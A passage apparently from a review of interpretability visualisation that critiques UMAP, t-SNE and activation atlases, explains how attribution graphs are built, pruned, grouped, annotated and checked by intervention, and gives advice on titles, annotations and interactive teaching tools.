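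Cashman and colleagues say misuse of these maps is common, but don't give an overall rate. They found researchers interpreting distances between clusters in maps that don't preserve those distances, putting gridlines and titles such as "UMAP1" on meaningless axes, and running statistical tests on coordinates that the projection had distorted. Papers often didn't report their settings, so readers can't rule out that the researchers chose the map that suited them. Many papers also treated a visible separation as proof that a measurement could tell two groups apart. To support that claim, Cashman and colleagues suggest training a classifier on all the dimensions, which loses no information.

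One of their criticisms seems too broad. They consider PCA unsuitable for finding clusters, and warn that clusters seen in such a map may not exist in the full space. PCA often hides clusters by overlapping them, but when it shows an empty strip between two groups, that gap also exists in the full data. The gap can still be due to chance when there are few points, and one of the papers had only seven points.

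The survey excluded work on neural networks, so we can't infer from these findings how often researchers misread maps of networks. Those researchers face the same temptations, and they seldom have an independent way to check a map, such as the known cell types that biologists can use.

### Maps of a network's activations

The best-known map of activations is the activation atlas. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) ran a million photographs through the image classifier InceptionV1 and took the activations at one random position in each photograph. They used UMAP to arrange these activations, each a list of hundreds of numbers, on a plane. They then laid a grid over the plane, averaged the activations in each cell, and drew an optimised image for each average. The atlas for a middle layer shows animal heads, fur, beaches, lettering,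 crowds and fruit.

The atlas makes a million points readable, but each step can introduce errors. UMAP may put unrelated activations in one cell, and their average may be a combination that never occurs. If half the points in a cell have activations of (1, 0) and half have (0, 1), the image shows what excites the average, (0.5, 0.5). The size of the cells is also arbitrary, and large ones can hide important features. The doubts about optimised images apply to every cell. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues tried clustering algorithms instead of a grid, which by definition give averages close to real activations. They preferred the grid because its images looked better and it allowed zooming, which are good reasons when exploring a network but weak ones when gathering evidence about it.

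"Activation Atlas" traces paths across the atlas, such as one from a single person to a crowd, but notes that nobody knows what these paths do in the original space. Similar features have unrelated positions in the atlases of two layers, and atlases of two slightly different models can't usefully be compared.

The researchers' most convincing finding came from a chart whose horizontal axis showed how much more each activation supported "great white shark" than "grey whale". They used t-SNE only to sort the activations vertically. An image on the shark side resembled both the stitching on a baseball and a shark's mouth. When the researchers pasted a baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, the classifier changed its answer to great white shark. They tried ten such patches for different pairs of classes on 1,000 photographs each, and the classifier changed its answer to the intended class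 for about two in five photographs. They selected the examples, so this isn't the success rate for patches in general, but pasting in a patch tests how the network responds to a changed image, which inspecting the map can't do.

### A moving projection

Li, Zhao and Scheidegger (2020) argued for simpler projections in *Visualizing Neural Networks with the Grand Tour*. The Grand Tour, an older technique, slowly rotates the data in all their dimensions and shows a flat projection as they turn. The projection is linear, so straight lines stay straight and changing one point moves only that point.

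Their main example is a classifier of handwritten digits, whose last layer gives ten probabilities. The network learned to recognise most digits early, but recognised 1 only after 14 passes through the training data and 7 only after 21. In the linear projection, all the points for 1 visibly move to their own corner, and later all the points for 7 move to theirs. In t-SNE and UMAP maps, each point's position depends on the whole dataset, so every point shifts from one pass to the next. This makes the changes for 1 and 7 hard to notice. These maps kept changing even after the network had settled down.

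A line chart of the error for each digit shows the same event more simply, as Li, Zhao and Scheidegger acknowledge, but people would only think to draw one if they already suspected that the digits differ. The main reason to use a projection is that it helps when nobody yet knows which axis to draw.

The linear view can also show whether a classifier is confusing two classes or three. A user can drag the corners for sandals, sneakers and ankle boots into a triangle. An image with equal probabilities for two of them then lands halfway along an edge, and one with equal probabilities for all three lands in the middle. Most of the confused shoes lay along the edges, so the network was usually confusing two kinds. Pullovers, coats and shirts filled the interior of their triangle, which indicates confusion among all three. UMAP separated the three kinds of shoe but didn't show whether the network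 was confusing two of them or all three.

Ten probabilities are an easy case because each dimension has a name and the ten form only 45 pairs. GPT-2's 768 activations form 294,528 pairs, so a viewer would have to watch a very long tour to see an interesting angle. Li, Zhao and Scheidegger accept that t-SNE and UMAP use two dimensions better when the aim is to find groups. For activations in the middle of a language model, a PCA map or a projection onto a few chosen directions is a more practical linear view than a tour.

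### A map of features beside a graph of neighbours

On a map of a sparse autoencoder's features, each point represents a feature's direction, and features with similar directions should be close together. In 768 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically within about 0.04 of zero, so unrelated features are all almost equally far apart. This resembles the data on which t-SNE and UMAP were least stable. Real features also have neighbours with similar directions, and a map may well keep those together, but the arrangement of unrelated groups probably means very little.

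*Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) pairs the UMAP with a graph called a ball mapper. The tool covers about 65,000 features in each of 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B, but shows only those whose labels are similar to a chosen list of concepts, such as foods and animals. To build the ball mapper, an algorithm picks some of the features as centres, so that every feature lies within a set radius of at least one centre. Each centre and the features within that radius become a node, and a line joins any two nodes that share a feature.

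Suppose five points lie on a line at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10. With a radius of 1 and centres at 0, 2 and 10, the nodes are {0, 1}, {1, 2, 3} and {10}, and an edge joins the first two because they share the point at 1. With a radius of 0.5 there are five nodes, and with a radius of 10 there can be one. The graph depends on the radius, but unlike UMAP it works directly with distances in the full space.

One node in the graph contained three features about music albums. Two of them were each other's true nearest neighbours, but the UMAP misrepresented how close they were. Another node contained sugar, honey and bee, which connects food with animals. In the middle layers, the UMAP showed two large clusters where the graph showed many smaller ones.

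Yan and colleagues present a few selected cases and no test with users, so it is too early to say whether people draw better conclusions from the pair. The selection also relies on machine-written labels, and Kim and colleagues found that such labels fitted only about half the features they examined. Still, the design deals with the main weakness of a map. When a user clicks a feature, the tool highlights its three nearest features, so the user can see whether the UMAP has scattered them.

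### Checking a map before relying on it

*On UMAP's true loss function* (2021) warns readers never to accept insights from UMAP without validating them by experiment. The following steps apply this advice.

1. **Test the claim in the original space.** If the claim is that two groups of texts differ, calculate their silhouette score from the full activations, and compare it with the scores after shuffling the group names. A low score may reflect noise in many dimensions, so check as well how many of each point's nearest neighbours belong to its group. Groups that somebody first noticed on the map need new texts for this test.

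2. **Find out whether the data or the drawing is at fault.** van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025), in *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, examine the network of neighbours that t-SNE or UMAP builds before it places any points. Precision is the share of a point's link weight that goes to points with the same label. If a point has 15 equal links and 12 lead to its own group, its precision is 0.8. Recall is the share of the group that the point is linked to. If expected clusters are missing from these links, no layout can be relied on to show them. If they are present in the links but absent from the map, the layout has lost them.

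3. **Repeat the map with other seeds and settings.** A seed fixes the program's random choices. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) reports on repeated UMAP runs for 31 datasets, up to 1,000 runs each. Stability varied greatly. For one dataset of circles, even the number of visible clusters changed between runs with the same settings. The researchers varied only the seed, so it is also necessary to try several perplexities or numbers of neighbours.

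4. **Disturb the data.** Agreement between runs isn't enough. In the same experiments, UMAP drew nearly identical maps of pure random noise 1,000 times, always with the same false dense and empty patches. Adding noise of 1 or 5 per cent to the data before each run reduced such patterns with little effect on the average quality of the maps. Larger amounts damaged local neighbourhoods. A map of random points with the same number of dimensions is another useful control.

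5. **Show how much the map moves.** The runs first have to be rotated, shifted and scaled to match, since a map has no natural orientation. The ensemble researchers then tried five displays: a map of median positions coloured by movement, small multiples, ellipses around each point, lines that trace its movement, and a density plot of all runs. They haven't tested which one people read best. Small multiples are a sensible default for a claim about clusters, because readers can see whether a cluster survives. Ellipses suit a claim about particular points. A median map alone can mislead, since taking the median of each coordinate separately may put a point where no run did. Three runs at (0, 0), (1, 5) and (5, 1) give (1, 1).

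The caption should name the method, its settings, the number of points and the number of runs. For PCA it should also give the share of variance along each axis.

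## Cutting a computation down to a readable graph

A map of features can show which ones are similar, but not how some of them activated others and led to an answer. An attribution graph is meant to show this for one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how researchers at Anthropic build these graphs. In one example, an 18-layer research model continues an invented name, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", with "DAG". The finished figure explains the answer with a few labelled boxes and arrows. The data behind such a figure can include millions of connections, so most of the work is deciding what to remove.

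### Nodes and edges

The features in the graph come from a cross-layer transcoder. An ordinary transcoder imitates a single MLP, but each feature of a cross-layer transcoder reads the activations at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model has 10 million features, of which an average of 88 are active on each token.

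When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the model's MLPs with the transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same on only half of their test prompts. So for each prompt they study, they add back the difference between the transcoder's output and the true MLP output. They also hold fixed the attention weights and the factors that rescale activations between steps. The result matches the original model exactly on that prompt, but only because they built it to, so the match isn't evidence that the two work in the same way.

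The graph has four types of node:

- an input token's embedding;
- a feature that is active at one token;
- an error node, which stands for what the transcoder got wrong at one layer and token;
- a possible next token.

The edge from a source feature *s* to a target *t* is

*A*(*s*→*t*) = *a*ₛ × *w*(*s*→*t*)

where *a*ₛ is the activation of the source and *w* is the effect of one unit of that activation on the target's input. Suppose a feature for "digital" has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a feature that promotes words beginning with D. The edge is then 4 × 0.5 = 2. If the target's other incoming edges are 1.5 and −0.5, its total input is 3, and it becomes active if that exceeds its threshold. Within the fixed version of the model this sum is exact, which is a real advantage over attribution methods that only estimate contributions. The weight holds for one prompt only, because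 it depends on where the attention heads attended.

### Pruning

A pruning program keeps the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. It ignores the signs of the edges and divides each edge into a node by the total for that node, which turns the edges into shares. It then multiplies the shares along every path to the output and adds up the paths. If the matrix *A* now holds the shares, the influence of every node on every other is

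*B* = *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + … = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ − *I*

where *A* covers paths of one step, *A*² paths of two steps, and so on, and *I* is the identity matrix.

Suppose the output receives edges of 8 from feature P and 2 from feature Q, and P receives 3 from R and −1 from S. P has an influence of 0.8 and Q of 0.2. R supplies three quarters of P's input by absolute value, so its influence is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6, and S has the remaining 0.2. The four influences add up to 1.8. With a threshold of 80 per cent, the program keeps P and R, which account for 78 per cent of the total, and drops Q and S. The reader then sees an edge of 3 into P but not the −1 from S, so P's input looks like 3 when it was 2.

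By default, Ameisen and colleagues keep the nodes that account for 80 per cent of the influence, then the edges that account for 98 per cent of what remains. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. It reduces a measure called completeness by about 20 per cent. Completeness is the share of the nodes' input that comes from nodes still in the graph, with influential nodes counting for more. Ameisen and colleagues call their thresholds arbitrary. They show the effect of other node thresholds on a similar prompt, about an "International Advanced Security Group":

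| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 137 removes 99 and loses 0.04, while cutting it from 55 to 27 removes only 28 and loses 0.12. For this prompt, the 90 per cent graph is better for exploring, and the smaller ones are easier to print.

The same threshold can leave graphs of very different sizes. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) still had about 585 features at a threshold of 70 per cent, with Google's Gemma 2 2B and single-layer transcoders. Edge thresholds also vary. The worked example in the public library described in *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) keeps 95 per cent of edge influence instead of 98. The caption of an attribution graph should therefore give both thresholds, the transcoder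 and the remaining completeness.

Researchers can also get a smaller graph by training the transcoder to use fewer features. In *The Circuits Research Landscape*, a joint review by researchers from five organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) report that using either this method or pruning alone gives worse graphs of a given size than combining them. They recommend training with roughly five to ten times as many active features as the final graph should have, then pruning the excess.

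### From hundreds of nodes to a few boxes

A pruned graph often still contains hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so researchers explore it interactively. In Hanna and colleagues' display, selecting a node shows its strongest connections and its feature page. The user pins nodes that seem important, and the pinned nodes appear in a separate, smaller graph.

The user can then combine nodes into a supernode, which the figure treats as one. On the acronym prompt, three features are active on "Digital", each responding to the word in different cases and contexts. Ameisen and colleagues draw them as one box because these differences don't matter here. All three contribute the information that the word begins with D, and all have positive edges to the same later nodes. In general, they want the members of a supernode to excite each other and to have effects of the same sign on later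 nodes.

The edge between two supernodes is a weighted average. For each feature in the target group, the program calculates the share of its input that comes from the source group. It weights each feature by the share of its input that comes from outside the target group, so features that get most of their input from within the group have little effect on the edge. Suppose one target feature gets 80 per cent of its input from outside and 40 per cent from the source group, and another gets 20 per cent from outside and 10 per cent from the source group. The edge is (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1) / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.34, where a plain average would give 0.25.

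The researchers label a feature using its feature page and its connections in the graph. Features in early layers often respond to a particular word, and those in late layers often promote one. The researchers label a feature that promotes "DAG" as "say DAG". Features in the middle layers are harder to label. A label may fit only the prompt being studied. For example, in a graph about the basketball player Michael Jordan, the supernode labelled with his name includes a feature that responds more strongly to "synergy".

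The finished diagram has the prompt at the bottom and "DAG" at the top. Paths lead from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for saying each word's initial in the right place. Those features feed into "say DAG" and the output. Other boxes represent being inside an acronym and the N already in the prompt. "National" has hardly any influence, perhaps because it mainly affects where the model attends.

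The 20 per cent loss applies to the pruned graph, not to this diagram. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the behaviour their simplified diagrams explain, because the diagrams leave out parts that are necessary but uninteresting, such as features for "this is a math problem". That is reasonable in a figure meant to communicate one mechanism, but a reader could easily mistake the pruned graph's score for the diagram's.

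Supernodes also make it risky to compare graphs. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, continues with "during", and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Two graphs may therefore each have a box labelled "say during" even though the boxes share no features.

### What the graph can't explain

A graph that holds attention fixed can't show why information moved from one token to another, as in the "Aunt Sally" example. In one multiple-choice question, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly chose option B, 1945, as the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer to the letter B in the list of options, but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year.

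Kamath and colleagues later found that the relevant attention heads attend to options with a "correct answer" feature. They tested this by suppressing the feature on B and adding it to the wrong options. Their extended graphs also record how much each head contributed to an edge. To do this, they replaced the transcoder with sparse autoencoders at every layer, so effects that pass through MLPs are no longer exactly linear and may hold only for the prompt being studied. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* instead adds a separate type of node for attention, in graphs of the small model Qwen3-1.7B.

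Error nodes have edges leading out but none leading in, so a path traced back from the output stops at them. This can hide the whole mechanism. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for malware disguised with scrambled letters and capitals, but Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace what had led to the refusal because almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node.

The graph leaves out inactive features, though their inactivity may be what matters. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for "can't answer" are active unless features for a known person or fact suppress them. A graph of a confident answer therefore omits the "can't answer" features. The researchers found these suppressed features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

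Finally, a cross-layer transcoder can shorten the computation itself. On a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and requires Copenhagen's country as the answer, single-layer transcoders gave a path through seven successive Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder reduced these to features in the first layer. The shorter path is much easier to read, but if the original model passes information back and forth between Copenhagen and Denmark features, the graph can't show it.

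### A plot made for addition

For arithmetic, Ameisen and colleagues improved on the sample of texts on a feature page by giving Claude 3.5 Haiku all 10,000 sums from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99 and recording each feature's activation on the equals sign. They drew the results as an operand plot, a square with the first number along one side and the second along the other.

In an operand plot, a feature that depends on the total produces diagonal lines, because sums that have the same total, such as 36 + 59 and 37 + 58, lie on the same diagonal. A feature that depends on the last digits produces a regular grid. The plot describes the feature completely for these problems because it includes every two-digit sum.

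An operand plot makes it possible to correct a mistake the researchers had made from text examples. They thought one feature meant "the sum ends in 5", because such a sum followed it in the text, but it responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. These two kinds of feature look alike in a list of texts but are easy to tell apart in the plot. A feature that requires the first number to end in 6 and the second in 9 fills 100 of the 10,000 cells, while a feature for every sum ending in 5 fills 1,000, including those 100.

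For 36 + 59, the supernode diagram has separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. One path combines 6 and 9 to get a last digit of 5, others estimate the size with varying precision, and together they give 95.

The intermediate steps exist for a mathematical reason. A feature's input is a constant plus a contribution from each number, so for any numbers its inputs satisfy

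*f*(1 + 4) + *f*(2 + 3) = *f*(1 + 3) + *f*(2 + 4)

If the feature is active on both sums on the left, which equal 5, the right side must be positive too, so the feature is also active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. So no single step can produce a feature that is active only when the sum is 5. The model first needs features for particular combinations, like 6 with 9, which later features can put together.

However, operand plots describe the transcoder's features, which may not divide up the computation the way the model does. Lindsey and colleagues note that other researchers found language models representing numbers as a helix and adding them using trigonometry, while attribution graphs show tables of digit combinations instead. They suspect that transcoders "shatter" such shapes because they are trained to preserve information but not geometry.

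### From one prompt to every prompt

Lindsey and colleagues call attribution graphs "execution traces". A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds any two numbers. For a general picture, the obvious thing to draw is the part of each connection that doesn't depend on the prompt, called the virtual weight:

*V*(*s*, *t*) = (Σ_ℓ *d*(*s*, ℓ)) · *e*(*t*)

Here *d*(*s*, ℓ) is the direction the source writes at layer ℓ, and *e*(*t*) is the direction the target reads. The sum runs from the source's layer to the layer just before the target's. On a given prompt, an edge equals the source's activation times the virtual weight, plus the contribution that passes through attention, which the virtual weight omits.

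Most virtual weights are misleading because of interference. Millions of features write to and read from a space with far fewer dimensions, so almost every pair of features has some weight between them, even if no text ever activates both. Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest connections of a feature that promotes names of games, and many had no clear relation to games. They also checked a sample of connections against about 150 million tokens and found that even among the strongest one in a million, a significant proportion joined features that were never active together.

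Interference is less of a problem in an attribution graph because the edge from an inactive source is zero. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) write that they studied attribution graphs mainly to avoid interference.

One repair is to weight each connection by how active the source is when the target is active. Ameisen and colleagues call this target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA:

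TWERA(*s*, *t*) = *V*(*s*, *t*) × E[*a*ₛ*a*ₜ] / E[*a*ₜ]

where E is the average over a dataset. The fraction is an average of the source's activation in which the tokens that activate the target most count most. Four invented sources of one target show what the formula does:

| Source | Virtual weight | Weighted average activation | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never active with the target | 5 | 0 | 0 |
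| Often active with it | 0.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Very active almost everywhere | 0.05 | 60 | 3 |
| Always silences the target | −6 | 0 | 0 |

The formula correctly removes the first connection, but it also moves the third to the top despite its tiny weight and removes the fourth, which may be the most important. Ameisen and colleagues found both distortions in practice. Many extremely small weights got high TWERA values, and the method handled inhibition badly. TWERA still made many more of the top connections interpretable for the game feature. *Circuit Insights* (2025) objects that the result depends on the dataset used for the averages and so doesn't describe the weights alone. A figure based on TWERA should name that dataset and show the raw weights beside the adjusted ones, as Ameisen and colleagues do.

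*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) instead checks its ranking of all the weights by setting those below a cut-off to zero and measuring the loss. The test used a toy model with a 128 by 128 matrix of virtual weights, some useful for the task and some interference. With a suitable cut-off, the loss was lower than with every weight in place, so some of the interference was harmful. The effect on the loss is a better criterion than being active together, but it is very easy to apply in a toy model.

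For now, the more convincing global pictures cover narrow domains. For addition, Ameisen and colleagues kept only the features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 problems and drew their virtual weights without correction. Most connections made sense when they compared the operand plots at each end. For example, features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8 both feed features for numbers ending in 5.

### Can a program do the grouping?

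In March 2025, Ameisen and colleagues reported that no automatic method could produce all the groupings they needed, and that human-written labels were generally more reliable. Fully annotating a graph can take a researcher one to two hours, so several teams have tried to automate the work. They use different criteria for deciding whether two features are alike.

Patel and colleagues have a language model, GPT-5 mini, describe each feature from five texts that activate it and from the tokens it promotes or suppresses. The model then sorts the descriptions into groups, which costs about 5 cents for a graph of 40 to 80 features and 60 cents for one of 585.

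Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, label features by comparing their activations on related prompts. On "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", one feature of Gemma 2 2B was most active on "is", so it might seem to detect that verb. On four or five variants written by a language model, it also peaked on "the" and "as", usually just before the word "capital". Fixed rules therefore label it "Say (capital)". A user can trace every label to the rule that produced it, which is harder when a language model chooses the labels.

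*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups neurons by their causes and effects. For each neuron, it calculates which input tokens drive the neuron and which possible next tokens the neuron raises or lowers. It then measures how similar two neurons are on each list, sets negative similarities to zero, and combines the two results, *a* and *b*, using the harmonic mean, 2*ab*/(*a* + *b*). Similarities of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.5. This mostly separates neurons that respond to the same words but push the answer in opposite directions. The user still has to choose the number of groups.

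All three teams compared their results with people's, on graphs that people had already annotated:

| Test | Program | People | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues: picking a group's member from 10 descriptions | 81–93% | 67% | 22% |
| Patel and colleagues: picking texts that activate the group | 82–84% | 82% | 55% |
| Birardi and Paulo: changing the answer to Austin, out of 49 attempts | 40 | 38 | 0 |
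| Arora and colleagues: predicting which tokens drive a group (correlation) | 0.77 | 0.78 | — |
| Arora and colleagues: predicting a group's effect on the output (correlation) | 0.81 | 0.65 | — |

The controls are groups of random features. The program's largest lead in percentage points, in the first row, is poor evidence that it groups features better. It formed its groups by comparing descriptions, so they should do well on a test that uses descriptions. A person who groups features by their role on the prompt may reasonably combine some whose descriptions are quite different. When the test used texts instead, people and the program did about equally well.

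The lead in the last row is also doubtful. Arora and colleagues tested descriptions of eight manually chosen groups. For each group, they compared the best of 20 machine-written descriptions with one expert's description. A language model made the predictions used to score the descriptions.

Birardi and Paulo's test is the most demanding because it changes the model's answer. They suppressed the features for another state's question and strengthened those for Dallas, Texas and Austin, then checked whether the model answered "Austin". The human annotation supplied only the features to strengthen, because nobody had annotated the other 49 states' graphs. A difference of two in 49 attempts is too small to be meaningful, but the difference from the controls is clear, since strengthening the most influential features regardless of their labels worked at most 6 times.

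The automatic graph for Dallas also had a completeness of 0.83, compared with 0.70 for the human annotator's graph. But the automatic graph kept 458 features in eight groups, while the annotator's used 21 in five, so the annotator's result is more impressive for someone who wants a readable figure.

Birardi and Paulo's method was less consistent in other areas. It redirected 73 per cent of answers about all pairs of US states and 78 per cent about books, but 42 per cent about companies' founders and 19 per cent about painters. These rates come from searching for the best combination of groups and the best strength for each pair, so a first attempt would often fail.

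A plausible label can also be wrong about the direction of a group's effect. Arora and colleagues studied a prompt that leads Llama 3.1 8B to recommend taking five pills at once. The model gave harmful advice in 28 per cent of its replies. Switching off a group labelled "pills safety redirect" raised the rate to 88 per cent, as one would expect from its label. But switching off "medication safety deflection" reduced it to zero, and switching off "unsafe pill advice framing" raised it to 56 per cent, both the opposite of what one would expect.

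The March 2025 verdict no longer holds for simple questions of fact. Patel and colleagues tested 100 questions like the Dallas one, and in 97 their program found a group of features for the unstated intermediate step, such as Texas. In two of the others it overlooked the relevant features, and in one the pruning had removed them. On arithmetic, however, the labels were too coarse to show the known structure. Text examples had also misled Ameisen and colleagues on arithmetic, so better evidence about each feature, such as operand plots, would help the program more than a better way of sorting features.

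Automatic annotation already helps people choose which graphs to read. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs of sentences from Wikipedia, had a language model choose ten, and found two of them interesting. In one, Gemma 2 2B continued "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Features for rivers and streams were active although the text hadn't mentioned water, and Gemma went on to name the Flathead River.

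### Checking a graph by intervention

To test a graph, researchers change a supernode in the original model and check whether later supernodes and the output change as the graph predicts. On the acronym prompt, Ameisen and colleagues multiplied the activations in one supernode at a time by −1. Suppressing the features for a word weakened the features for saying its first letter. Suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" also weakened "say DA_".

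Some of these successes are nearly guaranteed. The experiments hold attention fixed, as the graph does, so changing a feature almost has to change the features it connects to directly. If A excites B and B excites C, a fall in C when someone suppresses A is much stronger evidence for the graph than a fall in B.

The researchers also had some freedom in choosing the settings. For each supernode, they picked the range of layers that had the largest effect on the output. They often needed to reverse a feature because setting it to zero had too little effect. Suppressing "say _A" by a factor of −1 hardly affected the answer, but a factor of −5 did, partly because that group has only one feature while "say D_" has six. The layers, the factor and the type of intervention all belong in the caption. The type matters because Hanna and colleagues' library by default recalculates the features within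 the chosen layers, while Ameisen and colleagues held the outputs there fixed.

The most informative experiments test a specific prediction that could fail. For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the graph has one path from his name and another from the word "sport". Suppressing either path greatly reduced the support for "basketball" but had less effect on the other path, as expected if the two run in parallel. For 36 + 59, suppressing the feature for a final 6 changed the answer to 98, which keeps the correct tens digit and has the last digit that 9 + 9 would give. But suppressing the feature for a final 9 gave 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest, so the match for 98 may be partly luck.

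Making the right answer less likely is weak evidence on its own. Birardi and Paulo studied four subjects, and in three of them random features suppressed the original answer more than the labelled features did, but rarely produced the intended new answer. An experiment that makes "DAG" less likely therefore needs a comparison with the same number of random features from the same layers.

Across 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect of removing the first feature from the model. When they disturbed the original model and the transcoder version in the same way, the changes pointed in similar directions one layer later, with a cosine of about 0.8, but diverged over further layers. Short paths in a graph are therefore more reliable than long ones. A figure could use solid arrows for links that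 an experiment has confirmed and dotted arrows for the rest.

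## Adding labels, text and interaction for readers and learners

Unlike the person who built it, someone who sees an attribution graph in a paper doesn't know what every box stands for, and a student may never have heard of a feature. Wu lists communication and education as separate goals. They need different additions to the same data, because a figure for communication has to convey a single finding, while one for education has to convey a mechanism that learners can apply to new cases.

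### One attention head, drawn for two purposes

In one GPT-2 head, "She" attends strongly to "nurse" and "He" attends more to "doctor". A diagram of this needs two copies of the sentence about the doctor and the nurse, one followed by each pronoun. Each copy needs only the lines from the pronoun to the two occupations, with the weights printed beside them. The title can state the finding: "In this head, 'She' attends mostly to 'nurse' and 'He' more to 'doctor'." The caption should give the head's layer and number, how many other sentences the maker tried, and the share in which the pattern held, so that readers can check the finding. "GPT-2 thinks nurses are women" would be a bad title, because the weights don't show that the head affected the output.

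A slider would add nothing to the figure about the nurse, but it can help in a lesson on attention, where the learner has to see how scores become weights. In "Data visualization empowers", the scores for "powers" were 2, 1, 0 and 1, which gave weights of 0.53, 0.20, 0.07 and 0.20. If the learner uses a slider to lower the score of "Data" from 2 to 1, the weights become 0.30, 0.30, 0.11 and 0.30. The weight of "visualization" rises by half, though its score hasn't changed, because the weights have to add up to 1. A learner who understands this can predict, without the slider, what happens in another sentence when one score goes up.

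### Titles and annotations

Words strongly influence what people take from a chart. *Quantifying Visualization Vibes* (2025) summarises earlier experiments in which the title was slanted or contradicted the data. Readers typically remembered the title's message. *Quick-View Takeaways* (2026) reports that, in a test with line charts from online news, the title's length and kind of message both changed which pattern people identified.

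The drawing also affects what readers notice. *How Does Title Framing Influence Pattern Identification in Line Charts?* (2026), apparently another version of the same paper, concludes that a conspicuous shape can guide readers when the title helps little. *My Model is Unfair, Do People Even Care?* (2023) cites an experiment in which readers of a line chart reported a conspicuous feature even though the caption described a less conspicuous one. A title about the line from "She" to "nurse" therefore works best if that line is the darkest thing in the figure and the rest is grey.

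The evidence on where to put the words is mixed. *The Role of Text in Visualizations* (2024) compared titles with annotations inside the chart. People's predictions agreed with the text in 56.0 per cent of cases with titles and 51.7 per cent with annotations, a difference that could easily be chance. Position made no clear difference to their judgements of bias either. *Striking a Balance* (2022) measured something else, whether the reader's own summary matched the text, and there the best position depended on what the text was about:

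| What the text describes | Position that readers' summaries matched most often |
|---|---|
| How the chart is built, such as its axes | Beside an axis |
| A statistic, such as a maximum | Beside the data point |
| An overall trend | The title |
| Outside events or context | Beside the data point |

For the attention head, this suggests putting the general pattern in the title and the weight, such as 0.9, beside its line. All these experiments used ordinary charts. People who read visualisations of a network's internals usually know less about the data than chart readers do, so they may rely even more on the words, but that is a guess.

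An annotation is worth adding when readers have never seen this kind of picture before. A note such as "This dark stripe means that nearly every token attends to the first one" shows them how to read the rest of a heatmap. Annotating a striking example can make a pattern seem more common than it is, so it helps to annotate an exception as well. Machine-written labels for features need as much care as any other text in the figure, because readers may remember a label without the evidence for it.

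### Colour, order and linked views

*Towards a pattern language for visualizing AI* suggests using colour, location and hyperlinks to connect text to a figure. If the article prints "query" in blue and "key" in orange, and the figure uses the same colours, readers don't have to keep checking a legend. This is worth doing when the text mentions the same few parts many times. A direct label is better when colour already stands for a number, as in a heatmap where darker blue means a larger weight, because blue for "query" would suggest a value.

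For large amounts of information, Wu recommends "Overview first, details on-demand", because people have limited attention. *CNN Explainer* (2020) describes a good example, a browser tool that teaches how an image classifier works. It starts with all the layers side by side. Clicking on a unit shows the intermediate results that produce it, and clicking again shows the arithmetic with the actual numbers. Neighbouring layers stay visible while distant ones fade, so learners can tell where in the network they are. Nine of the 16 students who tried it said they liked these transitions. If there is only one finding to show, though, an overview may just delay it.

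Linked views help when readers need to get from a summary to the cases behind it. In a grid of GPT-2's 144 attention heads, selecting a thumbnail could open that head's attention lines, and selecting a word in the sentence could highlight the matching row of the matrix. Wu's example is the Language Interpretability Tool, which shows several explanations of a model on one screen and updates them together. Printed figures can't respond to selections, but they can show a few of the same cases as small multiples.

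Johnson's catalogue also recommends a slow build, which introduces concepts and controls one at a time. The history of Transformer Explainer supports this. When Cho and colleagues tested an early version against a blog post with 145 people, 74 per cent preferred the tool, but some didn't know what to look at first. They then added a card that leads learners through the model in 20 steps and highlights the relevant parts in yellow. In the next study, users rated the card the most useful feature. Beginners using CNN Explainer had the same difficulty, and one asked for a step-by-step tutorial.

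Animation is less reliable for teaching. CNN Explainer shows a small window sliding across an image, which students enjoyed and often replayed, but they didn't say they understood the operation until they had read the annotations or opened the view showing the arithmetic. Animation is more clearly useful for helping readers keep track of things that move. If a dot travels to its new position, the reader can see that it is still the same dot, which Johnson calls object constancy.

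Letting readers supply the input is most useful when they have a prediction to test. One student expected a photograph of a red pepper to produce high values in the red channel, tried it, and was right. Another searched for difficult images and found one of a pizza with bell peppers. The network gave "bell pepper" a probability of 0.71 and "ladybug" 0.2, and the student suspected that a red dot in the picture explained the ladybug score. Free input can also produce results that nobody can interpret, so Johnson advises guiding it. A few prepared examples beside the text box would be enough guidance.

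### Does interaction improve understanding?

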